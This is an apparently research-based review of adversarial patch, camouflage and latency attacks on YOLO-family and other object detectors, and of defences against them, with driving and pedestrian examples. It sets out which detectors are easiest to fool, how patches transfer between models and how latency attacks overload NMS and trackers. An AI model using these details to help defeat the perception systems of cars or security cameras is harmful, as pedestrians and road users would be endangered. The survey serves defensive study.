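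Patches from RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS were exceptions. They transferred poorly at every model size, so size alone does not make a model a good surrogate. Patches from most other families also worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own did.

YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 resisted patches trained on other detector families better than the rest did, but only "as long as the networks are large enough". Bayer and colleagues measured how many mAP points each detector lost. This measure favours small models, yet they still did worse, which makes the result more convincing. The size of the gap is unclear because the team published the results as a colour-coded grid without a number for each model.

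Some of the damage came from covering the person. Patches of random noise barely lowered scores on INRIA, an older collection of photographs of people, but lowered them much more on COCO, where the scenes are more complex. A plain mid-grey square also affected every detector. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, in which software often fills empty parts of an image with the same grey.

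### Camouflage on rendered clothing

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), also from Fraunhofer IOSB, tested a less conspicuous pattern that resembles military camouflage. The pattern consists of flat patches of colour from a fixed palette. The attack can move the patches but can't change their colours. The researchers prepared the patterns on YOLOv10b, a mid-sized model, and put them on the clothes of computer-generated people.

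They then measured how much average precision (AP), here on a scale from 0 to 1, each detector lost compared with random camouflage in the same colours. The average loss was 0.37. YOLOv9e, the largest YOLOv9 model, lost the least, at 0.18. Surprisingly, the nano model YOLOv12n had the second-smallest loss, at 0.27. YOLOv9s and YOLOv10s, both small models but larger than nano, lost 0.50 and 0.51.

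The researchers attribute this to differences in starting scores. Even with random camouflage, the smallest models in a family scored about 20 AP points lower than the largest. If YOLOv9e started at 0.85 and YOLOv12n at 0.65, their losses would leave them with 0.67 and 0.38, or 79% and 58% of their starting scores. By that measure, the nano model would be clearly more fragile, although it ranks right behind the large one by points lost.

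This doesn't explain why YOLOv12n did so much better than YOLOv10s. YOLOv12n lost 53% as much AP as YOLOv10s, so it would have kept a smaller share of its starting score only if that score was less than 53% of YOLOv10s's. A 20-point gap in starting scores is too small for that if YOLOv10s started near YOLOv10b, which scored between 0.59 and 0.89 with random camouflage. YOLOv12n therefore probably did resist the pattern better. One likely reason is that YOLOv10s is closely related to the surrogate, which made the pattern unusually effective against it. The effects of size and family are hard to separate with only one surrogate.

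The camouflage was also sensitive to colour changes. It lost its effect when the researchers replaced the whole palette, and lightening a single dark green raised the detector's AP by up to 0.17. Printing inks, fabric and daylight all shift colours, and the researchers have not yet tested the patterns on real clothes.

### Does any box still touch the pedestrian?

mAP can make a patch look more dangerous to a pedestrian than it is. Suppose a patch on a pedestrian's stomach makes the detector draw a box around only the upper 40% of the body. The IoU with the correct box is 0.4, below the usual minimum of 0.5, so mAP counts a missed person and a false detection. But the car still knows that something is standing there.

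For this reason, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the practical attack success rate, which is the share of images in which at least one pedestrian is hidden. A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the pedestrian's own box.

Their rule makes the attack harder in one way, because a box that barely touches a pedestrian counts as detecting them, even if it belongs to someone nearby. But it also makes the attack easier in images with several people, because the patch needs to hide only one of them. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the attack succeeds in 20% of images with one person and 49% of images with three.

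Both features can distort a comparison between small and full-size detectors. Cao and colleagues treat each detector's own output on the clean image as the correct answer, so a full-size detector that finds more people also has more detections that the attack can remove, which raises the attacker's success rate. A full-size detector also draws more boxes that might touch a hidden person by chance, which lowers the success rate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how crowded the images are.

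### The tiny and full networks on driving images

Cao and colleagues tested 11 detectors on nine datasets, seven of which contain driving images. They prepared each patch on a single surrogate detector, using only INRIA photographs about 600 pixels wide. The driving images are 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, and pedestrians take up a much smaller part of them, so a patch that works on INRIA may fail on the road. Their method, P3A, therefore sometimes places the INRIA photographs in a larger empty frame so that people take up less of the image. It also targets candidate boxes that have both high confidence and a good position, because a badly placed box that survives the attack matters less.

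The table shows P3A's success rate in per cent, averaged over every dataset except INRIA. Rows are surrogates and columns are victims. A reader who swapped them would mistake weak victims for good surrogates. A separate comparison by Cao and colleagues, which uses only patches prepared on YOLOv2, has the same figures as the YOLOv2 row, which confirms that the rows are surrogates.

| Patch prepared on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny |
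|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 50 | 56 | 31 | 51 |
| YOLOv3 | 60 | 69 | 37 | 59 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 59 | 75 | 33 | 64 |
| YOLOv4 | 41 | 54 | 26 | 39 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 57 | 72 | 36 | 69 |
| YOLOv5 | 48 | 61 | 35 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55 | 74 | 34 | 56 |
| SSD | 70 | 86 | 44 | 67 |
| Random pattern | 17 | 21 | 18 | 23 |

The tiny network was easier to fool than its full version in every row. This was true for both the YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 pairs even when the patch was prepared on the full version. Excluding patches prepared on either member of a pair, the average success rate was 67% against YOLOv3-tiny and 54% against YOLOv3. It was 58% against YOLOv4-tiny and 36% against YOLOv4.

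Random patterns also succeeded 4 or 5 percentage points more often against the tiny networks. Covering part of the body could therefore explain some of each gap (about 13 and 22 points), but not most of it.

One possible reason is that YOLOv3-tiny lacks YOLOv3's finest grid, so a patch has fewer candidate boxes to suppress around each pedestrian. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and YOLOv3's larger backbone could matter just as much.

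Measured by mAP, the evidence that YOLOv3-tiny is easier to fool than YOLOv3 is weaker. The patch prepared on YOLOv2 left YOLOv3 with 16 mAP and YOLOv3-tiny with 26, although it completely hid a pedestrian from YOLOv3-tiny in slightly more images. YOLOv3 may have drawn badly placed boxes around people, which lower mAP but don't affect the practical success rate. YOLOv3-tiny had a lower mAP than its full-size version in five of the eight rows, and YOLOv4-tiny did in all eight.

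Cao and colleagues also tested a printed patch. They filmed with a phone while driving at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood still, facing the car, with the patch on their chest. From a distance of about 4 m, YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 2.3 consecutive seconds. Patches made with three older methods prevented detection for at most 0.4 seconds. When the person wore a blank sheet of paper, the model detected them with more than 90% confidence. They reported results only for YOLOv4-tiny, so the test doesn't show whether the full YOLOv4 would have detected the person.

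### Do larger surrogates make better patches?

P3A's results don't support Bayer and colleagues' finding that larger surrogates are better. To compare two surrogates fairly, we have to test their patches on the same detectors and exclude the surrogates themselves, which leaves six detectors. On these, patches prepared on YOLOv3 succeeded in 50% of images on average, and patches prepared on YOLOv3-tiny in 52%. YOLOv4-tiny was clearly a better surrogate than YOLOv4, with average success rates of 59% and 43%.

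YOLOv4 may be a poor surrogate because it is hard to attack. The patch prepared on it fooled YOLOv4 itself in only 26% of images, compared with 18% for a random pattern. A patch that barely fools its own surrogate probably does not exploit a weakness that other detectors share. The poor patches from YOLO-NAS in Bayer and colleagues' experiment may have a similar explanation.

The attack method also affects which surrogate works better. With T-SEA, the older method that P3A builds on, the full YOLOv3 was a slightly better surrogate than YOLOv3-tiny, at 47% to 45%, but YOLOv4-tiny was still better than YOLOv4. Larger surrogates may have an advantage within some recent families, but not among detectors in general.

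An attacker doesn't need a large or recent network either. P3A patches made using YOLOv3-tiny hid at least one pedestrian from YOLOv8 in 38% of images and from YOLO11 in 50%. There is no random-pattern result to compare with these figures, but on the older detectors a random pattern succeeded in roughly 16–23% of images. Even so, a manufacturer can't rely on a newer detector to stop patches made for the old one.

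### A second test of YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a patch designed to disrupt several stages of detection at once. It lowers the detector's confidence in its boxes, shifts them away from the person and interferes with non-maximum suppression (NMS). They prepared patches on eight detectors and tested them on INRIA and COCO.

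The table header in Yan and colleagues' paper puts the victim detectors in the rows, but the text puts them in the columns. The text is probably right, because otherwise every patch prepared on YOLOv2 would have reduced all eight detectors to about 1 mAP or less on INRIA, including Faster R-CNN, which kept 28 mAP against a patch made specifically for it. The table below therefore follows the text and shows each victim's mAP under attack.

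| Patch prepared on | YOLOv3, INRIA | YOLOv3-tiny, INRIA | YOLOv3, COCO | YOLOv3-tiny, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 9.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 11.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

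YOLOv3-tiny scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was on COCO with the patch prepared on the full YOLOv3, which naturally worked best against that network. If the header were right, YOLOv3-tiny would still score lower in 14 of the 16.

Yan and colleagues treat whatever each detector finds in the clean image as correct, so both networks start with a clean mAP of 100 and their scores under attack work like retained accuracy. These scores don't account for the people that the small model had already missed. Suppose that of 100 pedestrians, the full network finds 80 without a patch and the tiny one finds 50. If they keep 10% and 6% of these detections under attack, the full network still finds eight people and the tiny one three. The scores would be 10 and 6, which understates the difference.

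The objects that only the full network finds are probably the easiest to hide. This would lower the full network's score, as with the larger RTMDet models. YOLOv3-tiny still did worse, even though this may have given it an advantage.

The differences are still small in practical terms, because either detector would miss most people wearing one of these patches. Even the full YOLOv3 kept less than 15% of its clean accuracy against them, and less than 10% on COCO.

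Yan and colleagues also compared the two networks on INRIA under five older attacks. YOLOv3-tiny scored lower than YOLOv3 under four of them, in one case with 10 mAP to YOLOv3's 35. It scored higher only under UPC, the weakest of the five, with 64 mAP to YOLOv3's 54.

The printed patches, 24 cm square, worked best at 1 to 1.5 m, but 1.5 m was the longest distance tested. The results are therefore relevant to an indoor security camera but provide little evidence about a moving car.

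### Nano, small and medium detectors with similar accuracy

In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the nano, small and medium versions of YOLOv5 to find ships in satellite and aerial images. Without a patch, the three had close scores of 94.8, 96.6 and 96.9 AP, probably because the task has only one class and the ships are fairly large. The test therefore nearly avoids the differences in clean accuracy that complicate most comparisons of detector size.

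The table shows the share of ships, in per cent, that a basic patch hid from each detector.

| Patch prepared on | Nano | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 58.8 | 40.6 | 32.9 |
| Small | 47.4 | 48.2 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 34.3 | 33.5 | 42.0 |

When each detector was attacked with a patch made for it, the success rate fell with model size, from 59% for nano to 42% for medium. Patches made for the other two networks followed the same order, hiding an average of 41% of ships from the nano model, 37% from the small model and 32% from the medium one. Random patches hid only 7–11% of ships and did not affect the nano model more than the others. Since all three detectors were almost equally accurate, these results are some of the clearest evidence that a small network can be easier to fool for reasons other than low accuracy.

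The medium network was a worse surrogate than either smaller one. Its patches fooled the small model less often than nano's did, and fooled nano less often than the small model's did. Patches seem to have transferred best from the network closest in size to the target.

Liu and colleagues then improved the attack by randomly changing the brightness and sharpness of the ships, or adding simulated rain, while preparing the patch. This raised the success rate against the medium network from 42% to 54%, but the rate against the nano model stayed at about 58%. The small model was now the hardest of the three to fool, at 49%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the nano model has too little capacity to pick up the fine details that the improved patches exploit.

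A medium detector may therefore look robust partly because the attack was weak. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the larger YOLOv8 models also failed once the pixel-level noise was strong enough.

The improved attack's success rate when transferred from the medium network to nano is uncertain. Liu and colleagues' table gives 49.9%, but the 5.4-point improvement they describe would make it 39.7%. Either way, the nano model remains the easiest to fool with transferred patches. But ships seen from above are very different from pedestrians, and the three YOLOv5 models differ less in size than YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny do.

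### Simulated streets and larger traffic-light detectors

Pasted patches usually face the camera, which makes the attack easier than it would be on a street. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead put 23 published attacks on three-dimensional cars, people and traffic signs in the CARLA simulator. The main tests covered cars and people. For each attack, they generated 7,200 images using the same ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera angles, then ran 48 detectors on the images.

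Attacks on cars lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, but attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues attribute this difference to the design of the attacks. Many attacks on cars cover the whole vehicle with a pattern optimised in three dimensions, while most attacks on people use a flat patch that works only from certain directions. The attacks were also less effective than in the papers that introduced them, perhaps because the detectors were newer and the conditions more varied. Success rates measured with pasted patches, such as those reported by Cao and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, are therefore probably higher than a pedestrian wearing the same patch would achieve on the street.

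*PADetBench* can't show whether smaller detectors are easier to fool, because its main comparison uses only one version of each detector design. It does show that detectors with high accuracy on clean images aren't always robust to patches. The YOLO models and RTMDet, which are built for speed, were among the most robust, while some slower two-stage detectors did much worse.

Pavlitska and colleagues' work on traffic lights doesn't compare sizes under attack either. They found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8, which they attribute to YOLOv8's better training. They also compared sizes on clean images of the mobile traffic light, which looked different from the lights in the training data. The larger version did worse in all three model families. YOLOv7 scored 99.6 mAP and the larger YOLOv7x 79.4, while the smaller and larger RT-DETR scored 99.3 and 60.3. Most of the loss came from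 red lights. These results come from a small set of images of a single light, but they show that a larger detector can be less reliable on an unfamiliar object.

Pavlitska and colleagues used YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, for the drives on the test track. They knew its parameters when they made the patch. The car's software checked each detection against a map and earlier frames, but the patch still sometimes made the car treat a red light as green.

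## Can an attack slow a fast detector down?

A latency attack can slow down a detector that relies on non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes. The attack makes the network output thousands of boxes for objects that don't exist, and comparing those boxes can take longer than running the network. Researchers have measured slowdowns of more than tenfold on small embedded chips.

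Within a detector family, the smallest model usually loses the least time to attacks on speed, but it tends to lose the most accuracy under other attacks. Newer detectors that don't need non-maximum suppression (NMS) keep their speed, but false objects can still slow the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame.

### Millions of comparisons

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) used driving pictures in which only about 100 candidate boxes per picture passed the confidence threshold. A latency attack pushes thousands more above it. This slows NMS, which compares boxes in pairs, because $n$ boxes form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

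| Candidates | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 2,535 (all of YOLOv3-tiny's at 416 by 416 pixels) | 3.2 million |
| 10,647 (all of YOLOv3's at 416 by 416 pixels) | 57 million |
| 25,200 (all of YOLOv5's at 640 by 640 pixels) | 318 million |

YOLOv3 has about four times as many candidates as YOLOv3-tiny, but 18 times as many pairs for NMS to compare. These counts are upper limits, because an attack rarely lifts every candidate above the threshold, and the software may limit how many enter NMS or compare only boxes of the same class.

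The time doesn't grow in step with the pairs either, because a GPU compares many at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, approximate it as

$$T_{\text{NMS}} \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } |C| \le N \\ \alpha |C|^2 & \text{if } |C| > N \end{cases}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidates entering NMS, $T_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed overhead, and $N$ and $\alpha$ depend mainly on the chip. The number of boxes that survive NMS matters much less. In tests with artificial boxes, keeping all of them took only about twice as long as discarding nearly all of them.

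### From Phantom Sponges to Overload

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) designed a single perturbation that slows the detector when added to any picture. They optimized it to raise the confidence of as many candidates as possible, shrink their boxes so that they overlap less and NMS keeps more of them, and preserve the original detections. Preserving these detections makes the attack harder to notice, because the detector still finds a pedestrian but takes longer.

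Chen and colleagues kept only the first goal because their timing tests showed that the number of candidates affects processing time most. Their attack, Overload, concentrates on parts of the picture that still contain few false objects. They tested it on 1,000 COCO images with YOLOv5s and YOLOv5n, the small and nano versions of YOLOv5, on a Jetson NX, an embedded module. The median time per image rose from 11.5 to 128.9 ms for YOLOv5n and from 16.4 to 217.8 ms for YOLOv5s, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 6 m.

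The attack slowed detection less on faster chips. In a separate test with a stream of images, YOLOv5s slowed from 23 to 230 ms on the Jetson, from 11 to 62 ms on a GTX 1080 Ti and from 16 to 54 ms on an A100, a server GPU.

Overload can't attack live video because it computes a new perturbation for every picture, which took about three minutes for a batch of 16. It also reduced mAP to almost zero, so the boxes a car received would be wrong as well as late.

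### Smaller models produce fewer false boxes

Schoof and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges on four sizes of YOLOv5, using driving images and a desktop GPU. The table shows the results with one of the strongest settings. Arrows go from the result on clean images to the result on attacked images.

| | Nano | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering NMS | 85 → 8,825 | 103 → 11,972 | 117 → 13,059 | 128 → 14,606 |
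| NMS time (ms) | 0.9 → 3.8 | 0.8 → 7.5 | 0.8 → 7.3 | 1.1 → 13.1 |
| Total time (ms) | 9.8 → 13.6 | 9.4 → 16.4 | 12.1 → 18.9 | 17.7 → 30.0 |
| Original objects still detected | 43% | 40% | 31% | 29% |

The nano model slowed down the least and kept the most detections. Schoof and colleagues suggest that it is too simple to respond to the subtle patterns in the perturbation. The nano model was also less affected in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where it produced more than 20,000 false objects in over 60% of images, compared with over 90% for the small model.

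YOLOv3-tiny is probably even less exposed, because it produces so few candidates. Chen and colleagues' fastest attacked image on YOLOv5s had 4,098 candidates and took about 2 ms longer than an ordinary image. YOLOv3-tiny can't produce that many at 416 by 416 pixels. At 640 by 640 it can produce 6,000, and an image with nearly that many slowed YOLOv5n by about 3 ms. Both figures come from the fastest attacked images, so others might take somewhat longer, but a tenfold slowdown is unlikely on the same chip.

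Schoof and colleagues also tried to strengthen Phantom Sponges by penalising the overlap between boxes directly. They report that this increased NMS time by up to 550%, which matches a run on the small model where it rose from 0.8 ms to 5.2 ms. The original attack had no effect with those settings, but with better ones it raised NMS time to 7.5 ms. The new version has a clearer advantage in preserving the original detections, keeping 51% of them instead of 40% on the small model with the settings in the table.

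A large increase in NMS time can add only a modest delay overall. In the run where NMS time rose by 550%, the total time rose by about half, to 14.2 ms, which is still fast enough for 70 frames per second.

### Training a detector to fit its chip

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, developed a defence that takes the speed of the chip into account. They found that Jetson modules spend most of the extra time calculating overlaps, while desktop GPUs spend it moving data to and from the main processor. They therefore model the NMS time as

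$$T_{\text{NMS}} = \alpha \frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta \frac{|C|}{B}$$

where $S$ is the speed at which the GPU calculates overlaps, $B$ is the bandwidth between the GPU and the main processor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling factors. If the deadline is $T$ and the network takes $T_{\text{net}}$, NMS has $T - T_{\text{net}}$ left. At 30 frames per second, for example, a network that takes 20 ms leaves 13.3 ms. Solving for $|C|$ gives the largest number of candidates the chip can handle in time:

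$$|C|_{\max} = \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha}{S}\,(T - T_{\text{net}})} - \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

(The published solution has a minus sign under the root and lacks the last term. It would allow fewer candidates when there is more time, so it is probably a misprint.)

Wang and colleagues then used adversarial training to keep the number of candidates below this limit. Their training attack raises the objectness loss, which changes the detector's output in nearly the same way as Overload does. They noticed that false objects appear on empty background first, because creating them there takes less noise than on top of real objects. The training attack therefore uses a mask to keep most of the noise off real objects and on the background. A larger mask preserves more clean accuracy but lets through more false boxes, so the method starts with masks as large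 as the objects and shrinks them until the chip can handle the number of boxes.

The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 before and after this training. BDD is a collection of driving images.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean images | Under Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | PASCAL VOC | 55.8 → 48.5 | 5.2 → 33.3 |
| YOLOv5s | PASCAL VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s | PASCAL VOC | 82.5 → 72.6 | 7.7 → 66.5 |
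| YOLOv3-tiny | BDD | 30.4 → 18.3 | 0.4 → 16.8 |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4 → 39.3 | 5.7 → 36.0 |

On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. It also reduced accuracy on clean images, by an amount that depended heavily on the dataset. YOLOv5s lost 4.4 points on PASCAL VOC but 16.1 on driving images, almost a third of its score. YOLOv3-tiny lost 40% of its score on driving images, the largest proportional loss of the three detectors.

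YOLOv3-tiny benefited from adversarial training in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although it gained only 1–2 points in Canady and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different attacks, and Wang and colleagues trained with much weaker noise, at most 1/255. Still, the result suggests that YOLOv3-tiny is large enough to benefit from at least some kinds of adversarial training.

### Which detectors need this defence?

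The preprint of the same work, *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), includes times for detectors compiled with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up neural networks. All times are in milliseconds per image.

| Chip | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, Overload | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 21.7 |
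| GTX 1650 Ti (laptop) | 14.1 | 64.9 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super (desktop) | 6.3 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

After the defensive training, YOLOv5s took almost the same time under attack as on clean images on every chip. But YOLOv8s hardly slowed down even without that training. One likely reason is that YOLOv8 produces about 8,000 candidates, a third as many as YOLOv5, and therefore has about a tenth as many pairs to compare.

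On the Orin NX, the unprotected YOLOv8s stayed well within the 33 ms between video frames, so retraining it to save 3.5 ms would make little sense if that lowers clean mAP on driving images by 14 points. The better reason to retrain is that the same attack also destroys the model's accuracy.

### Random resizing

Schoof and colleagues' defence needs no retraining. It randomly changes each image's height before detection, which distorts the attacker's pattern. When they shrank images to 65–80% of their height, the large model's NMS time under attack fell from 11.2 to 1.1 ms, about the same as on clean images. The share of original objects detected rose from 42% to 76%.

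Resizing seems to reduce accuracy somewhat even when the attack fails. In one run on the small model, the attack failed and the detector still found 98.8% of the original objects, but shrinking the pictures lowered this to 90.2%. In a similar run on the nano model, the share fell from 98.2% to 84.9%. An attacker could also prepare the pattern on randomly resized pictures so that it still works after resizing. Schoof and colleagues did not test this.

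### How practical are the attacks?

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent evaluation, EVADE, that tested four latency attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector a car uses. In attacks on accuracy, by contrast, noise prepared on a large YOLOv8 also worked well on smaller ones. Phantom Sponges' universal pattern also failed when moved from one driving dataset to another.

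EVADE concluded that latency attacks can't push NMS past 100 ms on a GPU, which is hard to reconcile with the 418.5 ms measured on a Xavier NX. EVADE estimated the delay from artificial boxes rather than timing each attack on each chip, and the result also depends on the NMS software.

The attacks may also need fairly strong noise. In the tests reported in *Can't Slow me Down*, YOLOv5s lost little accuracy until the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeded about 20, and its accuracy collapsed only at 50–70. For a 640 by 640 image with colour values from 0 to 1, a length of 70 means a typical change of about 16/255 per value. But Chen and colleagues report about 20,000 false objects at a length of only 15.

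Most of these experiments changed the image digitally. The DetStorm attack instead projects light into the scene. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that it increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. DetStorm's code isn't public, so EVADE didn't include it.

### What a limit on boxes costs

A simple protection is to limit the number of boxes, but the limit has to apply before NMS. The YOLO software from Ultralytics lets up to 30,000 candidates into NMS and by default returns at most 300 boxes. In EVADE's tests, lowering the output limit to 10 reduced the attacked detectors' output to 6–8 boxes but didn't reduce the work, because NMS had already compared all the candidates. The limit of 30,000 doesn't help either, since even YOLOv5 has only about 25,000 candidates.

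Lowering the limit on candidates before NMS does little harm to detection on ordinary roads. In one of Chen and colleagues' clean images, 234 candidates produced 21 final boxes, or about 11 candidates per object. At that rate, a limit of 1,000 leaves room for about 90 objects, but a limit of 200 would drop some in a scene with 20 pedestrians. The software keeps the candidates with the highest confidence, so it would lose distant and partly hidden people first.

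A limit on how many boxes reach NMS keeps the detector fast during an attack, but even a generous limit can make it miss pedestrians. If 1,000 false boxes with a confidence of 0.9 fill the limit, a pedestrian detected at 0.6 never reaches NMS.

A time limit on processing has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that some systems process images in batches and skip the rest of a batch when time runs out, so one attacked image could make the system ignore several clean ones.

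### Detectors without NMS

YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR produce a fixed number of predictions and need no NMS. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked all three on a Jetson AGX Orin. Even the strongest attack changed their running time by at most 1%.

The tracker did slow down. It predicts where each tracked object should be in the new frame, then matches these predictions with the new detections. With $T$ tracked objects and $D$ detections, it scores $T \times D$ possible matches, and finding the best combination can take time that grows with the cube of the larger of $T$ and $D$. An unmatched detection can start a new track, which the tracker may keep for about 30 frames after its last match, so false objects accumulate from frame to frame.

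TrackFlood is a universal perturbation that creates many false detections and spreads them across the image, so the tracker treats them as separate objects. The table shows how many times longer detection and tracking together took on KITTI driving videos. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are two common trackers, and a missed deadline is a frame that took more than 33 ms.

| Detector | ByteTrack, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 32/255 | Deadlines missed, OC-SORT, 32/255 |
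|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18 | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

With the noise limited to 8/255, the delay was modest and neither tracker missed a deadline. Serious delays needed stronger noise. RT-DETR's factors are low because its network takes longer to run, so the same delay in the tracker is a smaller share of the total. They aren't evidence that RT-DETR protects the tracker better. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because it includes only nano YOLO models and one large RT-DETR.

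Using a detector with NMS doesn't protect the tracker either. SlowTrack, an earlier attack, raised the number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms, according to Gu, Gao and colleagues. The test used YOLOX-S, the model TIER IV adapted for its vehicles. Limiting the detector to 500 boxes per frame didn't stop the attack, because the false tracks built up over time.

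A much lower limit between detector and tracker works better but discards real detections. In *TrackFlood*, RT-DETR detected an average of 22.8 objects per clean frame. A limit of 10 reduced the slowdown at 8/255 from 8% to 1%, but kept only 42% of the clean detections. A limit of 20 was close to the average but still kept only 70%, because crowded frames lost detections while sparser frames were already below the limit. YOLO26-n detected only six objects per frame, so a limit of 10 kept 95% of them, but the slowdown fell only from 17% to 10%.

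## Can a small detector be defended and stay fast?

A small detector can keep its full speed if the whole defence happens during training. Adversarial training works this way, but small detectors seem to tolerate only mild versions of it. It also protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. Defences that run in the car can stop a wider range of printed patches, but the most effective of these defences make a small detector many times slower.

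These run-time defences add work to every frame. Input cleaning tries to remove the attack from the image before detection. An ensemble runs several detectors and combines their results. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot hide certain objects, but it usually has to run the detector many times on each image. To save time, some systems run a slow defence only when an initial check flags a possible attack, so an attacker can try to defeat that check instead of the detector.

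### Adversarial training for six sizes of EfficientDet

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. Changes to an image that raise the class loss can conflict with those that raise the position loss, so Zhang and Wang made a separate attacked image for each loss and trained on whichever one raised the total loss more.

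In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) built Det-AdvProp, a gentler method based on the same rule. They tested it on six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of single-stage detectors, from D0, with fewer than 4 million parameters, to the much larger D5. The network trains on each clean image together with a version attacked by FGSM, usually with a budget of only 1/255.

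Many networks rescale their features using averages measured on the training images, a step called batch normalisation. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones, so Det-AdvProp keeps a separate set for them and discards it after training. The finished detector has the same number of parameters and runs at the same speed as an ordinary one, but training takes about three times as long.

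Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the training attack. The untargeted version raises the loss on the correct answer as much as possible. The targeted version pushes the detector towards randomly chosen wrong labels, which usually does less damage. The table shows mAP on ordinary COCO images and on COCO-C, the same images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, snow and blur.

| Detector | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: targeted | Clean: untargeted | Corrupted: ordinary training | Corrupted: untargeted |
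|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 |

Training with untargeted attacks slightly lowered the clean accuracy of the three smallest detectors and raised that of the three largest. A difference of 0.1 points may be chance, but a stronger targeted attack had a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 2/255, D0 fell from 34.7 to 34.2, while D5 rose from 51.5 to 51.7. They suspect that strong attacks restrict a small network too much for it to fit the clean images well.

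The smallest detector still gained robustness to corruption. With ordinary training, D0 kept 62% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images and D5 kept 61%. After untargeted training, both kept 65%. This result is better for small networks than that of *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, where the models with the fewest parameters were the least robust to distorted images.

Chen and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp only on corrupted images and on photographs from another dataset, not on attacked images. It may offer little protection even against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because the perturbations used in training are far smaller than the 8/255 common in attack experiments.

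They also tried Zhang and Wang's stricter method on two detector sizes. It lowered clean mAP by 2.2 points for D1 (5.5% of its score) and 1.5 points for D3 (3.2%), so the smaller of the two lost more. The drop in both is consistent with the survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), which describes lost clean accuracy and slow training as general problems of adversarial training for detectors.

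The results fit those of Canady and colleagues, whose YOLOv3-tiny gained far less from adversarial training than the full YOLOv3. They may also help explain why Wang and colleagues could train YOLOv3-tiny to resist latency attacks, since their training noise was at most 1/255. A small detector can probably learn from attacked images if the attacks are mild enough, but training on mild attacks may not prepare it for strong ones.

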